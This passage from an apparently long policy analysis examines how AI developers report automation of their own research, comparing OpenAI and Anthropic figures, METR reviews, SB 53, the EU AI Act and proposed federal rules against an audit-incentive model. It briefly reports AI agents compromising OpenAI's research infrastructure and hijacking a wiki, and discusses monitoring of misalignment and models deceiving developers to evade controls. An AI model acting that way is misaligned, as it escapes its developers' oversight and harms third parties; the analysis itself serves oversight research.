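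No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. It would also cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, a lower bar than California law sets. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 1792*, lists six cosponsors and no progress beyond the Senate labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

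Grassley's bill and the California law protect employees but don't pay them for tips. Protection can make a reward more effective. If the employee who expected to lose $2 million could recover three-quarters of it in court, a $1 million reward would be enough, and at the SEC's top rate a fine of about $3.3 million could fund it. Without protection, the fine would have to be at least $13.3 million.

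The SEC's programme is the main route to a reward, and it covers only securities violations. An employee might earn a reward for exposing a developer that sells shares to the public and exaggerates its automation to investors. The programme probably would not cover the case that matters for safety, in which a developer understates its automation to a safety regulator but tells investors the truth.

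Groups that want stricter AI laws have not made whistleblowers their priority. IFP asks Congress to include whistleblower protection in transparency rules for automated research. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations cite "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but do not include whistleblower protection in their list of minimum requirements.

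The newest federal bills focus on testing AI models and blocking dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could see some of what employees see without owning shares in the developer or drawing a salary from it. They would still need access to the compute records, and a developer that knew where they worked could hold its most sensitive discussions elsewhere.

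## What AI developers have reported about automating their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. The companies chose what to measure and when to publish, so their reports are useful cases of voluntary self-reporting, but two companies are too few to show how the rest of the industry behaves.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, is the fullest of these accounts. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company counts eight hours of running time as a workday, so a researcher who left one agent on day and night would use three agent-workdays a day. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

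The figure measures time rather than results, so it would fall to about 1.55 if the agents did the same work twice as fast, even though the work would be no less automated.

The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so a price cut would lower them even if nobody changed how they worked.

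OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so they can differ a lot from the true rates. If 100 sessions included 50 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 30 that the classifier could not judge, the reported success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anything from 50% to 80%.

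OpenAI acknowledges several other limits. Its "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its usage data cover most but not all of its agents' work. Experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than before. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest.

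OpenAI also announced that it had reached a goal it set in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction a person may give. OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

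OpenAI had a reason to be generous in judging whether it had met its goal, because meeting it was good news for investors and recruits. If a law had required developers to pause once they had an AI research intern, OpenAI would have had a reason to read the same definition strictly. A regulator that borrowed the definition would therefore get a different measure from the one OpenAI used in September.

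The post also gives unusually specific data on what happens when a developer restricts its own research. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it limited its new Astra models to more secure systems because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that going to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by about 2%.

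A pause that covers only some models may therefore hurt a developer less than a regulator expects. The developer then gains less from shading its reports, so fewer audits are enough to deter shading. But the pause also slows research less than the regulator intended.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about some of its failures, such as when its agents hijacked a German wiki. According to Fortune, evidence of that incident emerged only just before the post appeared. OpenAI wants a law requiring developers to track their progress towards AI that improves itself, but a law about progress alone would not have covered the wiki incident.

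### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

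In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

When AI speeds up only some of a company's work, the company as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and does not help with the rest. A 12-week project would then take 6 weeks, 2 for the part AI helps with and 4 for the rest, so the project is only twice as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

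| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into the codebase that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| All code that Claude wrote, including scripts and experiments, by leaders' estimates | 2026 | 90% or more |
| Research work that AI led | August 2026 | 26% |
| Output per person compared with no AI, by staff estimates | March 2026 | 4 times |

Under the 50% limit in the running example, Anthropic would have to pause if the regulator counted code but not if it counted AI-led research. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would put agents at 76% of all working hours, but the same calculation isn't possible with Anthropic's figures. Either company could stay under the limit without misreporting anything.

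A developer's results also depend on how it picks its sample. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reported the first result in the main text and the second in a footnote. However, it warned in the main text that the comparison was uneven, and it could have left the second test out.

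### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave much evidence that the model was less capable than an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the top on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out a model as capable as an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that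 none of the 16 thought this was more likely than not.

METR reviewed the evidence behind this claim and published its findings in May. Anthropic had given it the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and written answers to its questions. METR learned that five of the 16 respondents had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people considered the threshold unlikely and one did not answer.

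METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found bigger problems in the survey itself. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would therefore have produced the same result as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance, and a 40% chance offers little reassurance when the question is whether a catastrophe is very unlikely. Staff also learned from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. One table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

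Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of 16 people think the model meets the threshold, and a quarter of those four and a quarter of the other 12 tick the wrong box. Then three of the four say yes, and so do three of the 12. If the company checks only the six who said yes, it corrects the three mistakes among them but misses the person who said no by mistake, so it reports three instead of four. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

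METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because AI could not fully automate research. METR said progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with the rating of very low risk, but concluded that the evidence in the report was not enough to support it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported the rating, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR also prepared a second version of its review to reflect the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

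The rating was therefore probably right, although the case for it was weak. A regulator that checked only whether last year's ratings had proved correct would have found nothing wrong with this one. The weakness would matter later, when a model was close to the threshold and the same survey produced the same result.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own experiments. In a trial in early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer.

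A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the programmer remembered it as taking 80. Nobody had a reason to mislead METR, but the error was still large enough to make a slowdown look like a speedup.

In February 2026, METR published a follow-up with newer tools. It estimated that programmers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and did not submit them. The people and tasks that gained the most were dropping out of the study, much as firms with something to hide opt out of voluntary disclosure, although the programmers were not trying to conceal anything.

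The gap between belief and measurement still matters for reports. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated their speed in March by the same proportion as the 2025 programmers, the true figure would have been 2.7 times instead of 4. But there is no reason to expect an error of the same size, or even in the same direction, now that models do whole tasks on their own. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to think its staff overestimated.

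The programmers believed their estimates, so a fine for lying would not have made those estimates more accurate. To get accurate figures on research speed, a regulator would have to require a measurement, such as a sample of tasks that staff do with and without AI. The follow-up suggests that such measurements are getting harder, since people may refuse to work without AI.

### Just under a factor of two

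Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

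Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate. But if that estimate is 1.97 with wide uncertainty, the chance that the true figure is above two is not much below half. A reader told only that research was "not yet" twice as fast would probably have guessed a much smaller chance. A developer can give the same impression with any uncertain figure near a threshold by reporting which side its best estimate is on but not how close it is.

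METR's own investigation did not settle whether the public wording was wrong. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That range includes both Anthropic's estimate and values well above it. The finding is also for October, three months after the period that the August report covered.

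Anthropic has promised to do more when its models pass certain thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

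These thresholds work like the contingent obligations in the principal-agent models, except that Anthropic wrote them, measures itself against them and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its updated threshold for the automation of AI research. A developer has good reasons to revise a threshold when tests stop working, and Anthropic announced the change. But an outsider comparing February with August has to account for the changed threshold as well as the different AI models.

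### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic has let METR look at its reports several times in 2026, and the terms have varied.

| METR's work | What it was based on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's research section (May) | The report, private supporting documents and written answers | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit |
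| Review of the August report's misalignment section (October) | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Assessment of faster research (November) | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the strongest evidence |

For the September assessment, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire that Anthropic had filled in and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests over ten working days. Most of the evidence was therefore a second self-report, which METR could check for consistency but not against the underlying records.

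METR's October review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. As in May, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

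The November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had much better access and much heavier redactions. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR itself found to have several plausible interpretations.

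A veto could mean that only favourable reviews are published, whereas a redacted review still has a conclusion. During the first review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR wants to remove the veto and keep only the redactions.

Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to a Japanese news article (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. They are closer to the inspectors that a regulator might send, except that Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement at any time.

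### Mistakes and motives

The errors that METR found in the February report all made the risk look lower. Anthropic counted a missing answer as reassuring, followed up only on worrying answers and left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in supporting software that staff had to imagine. In August, the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" also tended to make the risk look lower. By contrast, the headline figures in the companies' public essays, such as eight times as much code or 3.1 agent-workdays, make automation look far advanced. A developer that wanted to reassure regulators and impress investors would produce this pattern.

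An honest developer could also describe less automation in a risk report than in an essay on progress. The risk report assesses whether AI can replace researchers, which was still a long way off in February, while the essay describes how much people use AI, which was already a great deal. METR was also looking for places where the risk reports overstated safety, so it was less likely to notice errors in the other direction. The sample is very small, and most of the detailed outside checks concern one company that had invited them.

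Anthropic has also corrected itself to its own disadvantage. According to The Next Web, the August report revised February's rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" after Anthropic discovered that its safety filters had not been running on contractors' conversations with its models. The company also had Claude Mythos 5 review part of the draft against internal documents, and published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The trust that oversees Anthropic can order an outside audit of the report but has not done so.

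These corrections are evidence that the company does not hide everything unwelcome, but neither they nor anyone else's public figures can show what it left out. To find out whether a developer meant to mislead, an investigator would need the drafts and messages in which its staff chose the wording. For the August report, that would include records of who chose "not yet by a factor of 2" and what they knew about the estimate of 1.97. Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could produce such records.

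## Reporting rules in force and proposed, tested against the models

OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures voluntarily and could stop at any time. A law replaces that choice with something closer to a contract, which sets what a developer must report, who checks the report, the penalty for a false one and the regulator's response to a true one. The running example assumed strong terms: a pause costing $60 million if automation exceeds 50%, audits that find 80% of false figures, and a $300 million loss for any developer caught. No rule in force combines all of these.

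### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the state's law on frontier AI. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company that kept every model below the compute threshold would have nothing to report, no matter how much of its research AI agents did.

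A large developer must summarise for California's Office of Emergency Services "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. To count as catastrophic, a risk must pass the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

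The statute does not mention research automation. A developer whose agents do 65% of its research has to report this only if its own assessment links it to one of those disasters, and even then it need not give a percentage. The word "any" also allows strategic ignorance, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess risk from internal use. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

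The chance of an audit, p, is close to zero. The Office of Emergency Services must review safety incident reports, but the law does not require it to review the quarterly summaries or allow it to inspect a developer's records. Only the Attorney General can sue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and can verify what they claim. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has yet to deal with AI that fully automates AI research.

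A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both tests to be exempt, so the ban is stricter than a law that punishes only deliberate lies. A developer that guessed 45% without reading its compute logs could claim good faith, but a court might well find the guess unreasonable. Because the ban is about catastrophic risk, it might not cover a false automation figure with no stated link to a disaster. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" appeared in a risk report, but it matched the company's best estimate, so the exception would probably protect it.

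The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is far too little to deter misreporting when a truthful report would trigger an expensive duty. But SB 53 attaches hardly any duty to a truthful report. The state does nothing automatically when it receives one, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. At most, a high-risk assessment can oblige the developer to take the steps listed in its own framework. Developers may therefore report honestly because little depends on it, as German banks did on loans where their own estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold. If the law required an automation figure, this arrangement would make a good trial period for it.

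Of SB 53's provisions, the incident rules come closest to covering research automation. A developer must report a model that deceived it to get around its controls within 15 days of discovering the incident, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so a developer would probably not have to report an agent that quietly altered the results of one experiment.

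### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi describes the later two as inspired by California's. They probably share its gap on research automation. New York's law, the RAISE Act, does differ in its reporting deadline and fines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

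The European Union's AI Act has much stronger terms for checking and punishment than California's law. It sends disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California has developers publish most of theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these providers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for negligent or intentional violations,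 including wrong or misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. That would deter the running example's developer even if the Commission checked only one low report in eight. But the Act does not require developers to report on research automation. Its duties apply to models on the European market, so a model a company uses only for its own research is largely outside them. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding text, does list models "training other models" among possible risks. The Commission could probably ask about automation when it examined how a developer assesses risk, but the developer doesn't have to raise the subject.

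### A blueprint that asks for the figure

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would make developers report research automation directly. Rocco reports in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* that the advocacy group released the proposal in August 2026, after cyber incidents involving AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The law would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a company that sold nothing while its agents did research.

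The blueprint copies the system under which US public companies report to the SEC. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how automated their research is. The main figures would be the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories, and the share of the agents' output that a person examines. Staff estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, would only supplement them. Developers would also report whether human oversight meets a fixed definition, which covers, for example, whether reviewers have time to check an agent's output and can step in before it enters other work.

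Much of this fits the models well. An auditor can recount compute and review rates, unlike an impression of working four times as fast, and this raises q. The developer would have to keep the underlying records and would face penalties for losing them or for knowingly making a false statement. The developer that paid only $9.6 million on average by never measuring its share could not do that here, because the filing requires the measurement.

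The blueprint also promises that no developer will face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. Like Kaplow and Shavell's lighter fines for people who confess, this widens the difference between what a developer faces for an honest report and for a false one. But G stays above zero, because an honest report could still lead to a halt in development or deployment, which is not legally a penalty but can cost as much as one. Every developer would have to set thresholds and responses for five risks, including automated research, and its quarterly figures could show that it had crossed an automated research threshold. If the developer and the government then disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment should halt under the blueprint until they settled it.

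The rules on examiners would prevent much of what went wrong in Gujarat. At first, government staff would do all the examinations, and they would include a standing team like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers could join once enough of them existed. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. In the final phase, each risk would have two verifiers, one of them chosen by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

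The checks on the automation filings themselves are weaker. The regulator could examine a developer's records if a filing "warrants further examination", but a developer that slightly misreports its figures will file a report that looks unremarkable. Under the models, the regulator should check some low reports at random, whether or not they look suspicious. The blueprint also doesn't specify the size of the penalties, and it would be difficult to prove that a developer knew its figure was false if it had filed agents' jobs under a plausible but wrong category.

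The four-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers a material change, so a developer that checked its figures only at the end of each quarter would not discover changes in between. Requiring developers to calculate their compute shares every week would solve this. The blueprint is also right to protect developers that find and correct their own mistakes in good faith, but the protection should end when the regulator announces an examination. Otherwise it would work like Norway's penalty-free first warnings.

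### Two ratchets in the blueprint

An examination's findings "can tighten reporting obligations", so an honest filing can lead to more paperwork in later years. Suppose the extra reporting costs the running example's developer $5 million a year for the eight years left before the law expires. If each year's cost counts for 10% less than the one before, the total is worth about $26 million today. That raises the gain from shading from $60 million to $86 million, so the regulator has to audit 36% of low reports instead of 25%. The regulator could avoid most of this increase by tightening duties only after it finds a false or careless filing.

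The blueprint's other ratchet is in its safety standards, which can never fall below a level already set. A developer that demonstrates stronger measures can lead the government to require more of everyone in the next cycle. Suppose a developer's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a day and people check 300 of them, or 30%. If the regulator makes 30% the minimum and output then grows tenfold, the developer will need 3,000 checks a day. A developer that expects this has a reason to check only 10% from the start, or to check more without disclosing it.

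A developer has an incentive in the opposite direction, because the higher minimum would also apply to its competitors. If the extra checks cost the pioneer $10 million a year and each of its rivals $30 million, the pioneer may be glad to demonstrate them. But the developers with the most expensive safety work would still want everyone to hold back, much like the firms in Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder's experiment whose prices all followed the most efficient company. The group wants the ratchet because companies can now weaken their own safety commitments whenever they like. It would also let the technical rules relax when better safety methods provide the same protection more cheaply, which removes some of the danger. In the review example, a proven automatic checker could replace many of the human checks.

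In October, the same group made a narrower proposal that would require major developers to report whether their own AI helps build new models, and how much, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have already answered the first question publicly, so the amount is what matters, and it depends on the unit used to measure it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the proposal's timing to a White House task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, that is working out the government's relationship with developers.

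### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered many bills in 2026 and passed none that would require such reports. The most developed is probably the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its transparency rules as similar to California's and New York's, so it probably wouldn't require automation figures either. But it would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, which could pay for people able to check reports. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. A state that wanted its own law to require automation figures might have to wait until that period ended.

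In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Commission has its own investigators, so it would be more likely to conduct audits than a state Attorney General. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

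None of the proposed federal bills is close to becoming law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal. That may change when Democrats take the majority in January, and an industry coalition is already asking for rules (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

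The leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise loses some reputation, but only if the breach is discovered. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had told the Senate that companies decide how far such commitments go, and had asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### A waiting period for new models

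Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Independent testers would audit the companies, and outside evaluators would work inside them with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

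The most specific proposal is a waiting period. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help to improve later models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This contingent obligation makes an honest report expensive. If a pause costs a developer $6 million a week, as before, waiting 60 days costs $51 million and waiting 90 days costs $77 million. To deter lying, a regulator whose audits find 80% of false reports then has to check at least 21% of reports for the 60-day wait and 32% for the 90-day wait. These costs recur with every major model, and they could be much higher for one of the largest companies. If each day without its best model cost a developer $10 million, the 60-day wait would cost $600 million, while lying would cost only $240 million on average even if the regulator checked every report.

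The agency's power to lengthen the wait gives developers another reason to shade their reports, known as the ratchet effect. Suppose an honest report on one model leads the agency to require a 120-day wait for the developer's next model a year later. If each week of waiting costs the developer $6 million, the gain from shading rises from $51 million to about $98 million, and the minimum audit rate rises from 21% to 41%. A schedule that tied the length of the wait to published capability levels would remove much of this effect, as long as the agency kept to it.

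A developer could shade its reports by describing a new model as a modest improvement or by releasing its gains in steps each too small to count. It could also classify research as safety work, since the wait applies only to research that improves capabilities. A complete ban on use is easier to check than a percentage, because a single logged job is enough to prove a breach. Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to find that job, but they would still have to decide what it was for.

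Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. Lifland's figure also assumes that the wait covers every small improvement, and small improvements are where developers would have the most room to slant their reports. Research would continue with the previous model during the wait, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, so the wait might burden honest developers less and slow progress less than these figures suggest.

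Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may extend it. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the offer wholly inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that the offer would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Even so, it gives Anthropic a chance to learn whether its staff can tell which jobs break the rule.

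A legal version would bind competitors too, so an honest developer would not fall behind other honest ones. But the reward for being the only developer to cheat would rise, since only that developer would be using its newest model.

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that when automated research passes a threshold, the government should encourage companies to move resources elsewhere, for example into serving customers and building applications. This could cost developers less than a pause. If the redirected compute earned back $40 million of the $60 million cost of a pause, G would be $20 million and the regulator could deter shading by auditing one low report in 12.

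### Objections and replies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. He argues that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that startups cannot, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses now build. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, also report safety advocates' counterargument that small models carry risks too, especially those anyone can download and modify.

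For automation reports, a better reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Suppose filings and examinations cost each covered developer $10 million a year. That is a tenth of the training budget of a company at the blueprint's $100 million threshold, but only a thousandth of a $10 billion budget. The objection therefore has some merit for companies near the threshold and almost none for startups below it. The government could remove most of the remaining burden by paying for the examinations of the smallest covered companies.

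Regulators are at greater risk of capture when they choose definitions. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals but no clear rules. If the companies supplied the missing rules, they could decide which compute counts as autonomous. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei at least wants federal law to keep developers liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, and to let states go further in most areas.

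Some critics doubt that anyone can measure automation well enough to regulate it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal blueprint from June, reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. In comments on that blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that its main requirements depend on metrics for self-improvement, certified assessors and other things that do not exist yet and will take years to build. This is a good argument against tying a pause to a measure of research speed today, but a weaker one against counting compute and human reviews, which developers can begin now, before any regulatory action depends on the figures.

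Developers worry that filings will reveal how they do research, while others worry that confidential filings will leave the public uninformed. California lets only officials who need the summaries see them. The August blueprint would keep most filings confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report on the industry as a whole. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours more openness, including public information on each company's progress towards automating its research and on any resulting incidents, partly because it would help scientists understand what is happening.

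Publishing the reports would make it harder for a developer to tell regulators one thing and investors another, but it would also give a developer worried about competitors a second reason to understate its figures. A confidential filing can provide much of the same protection if the regulator compares it with the company's public statements. A developer that publicly claims 3.1 agent-workdays for every human one but files a figure of 20% would then have to explain the difference.

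The table sets out the main rules against the terms of the truth-telling condition, p × q × F ≥ G.

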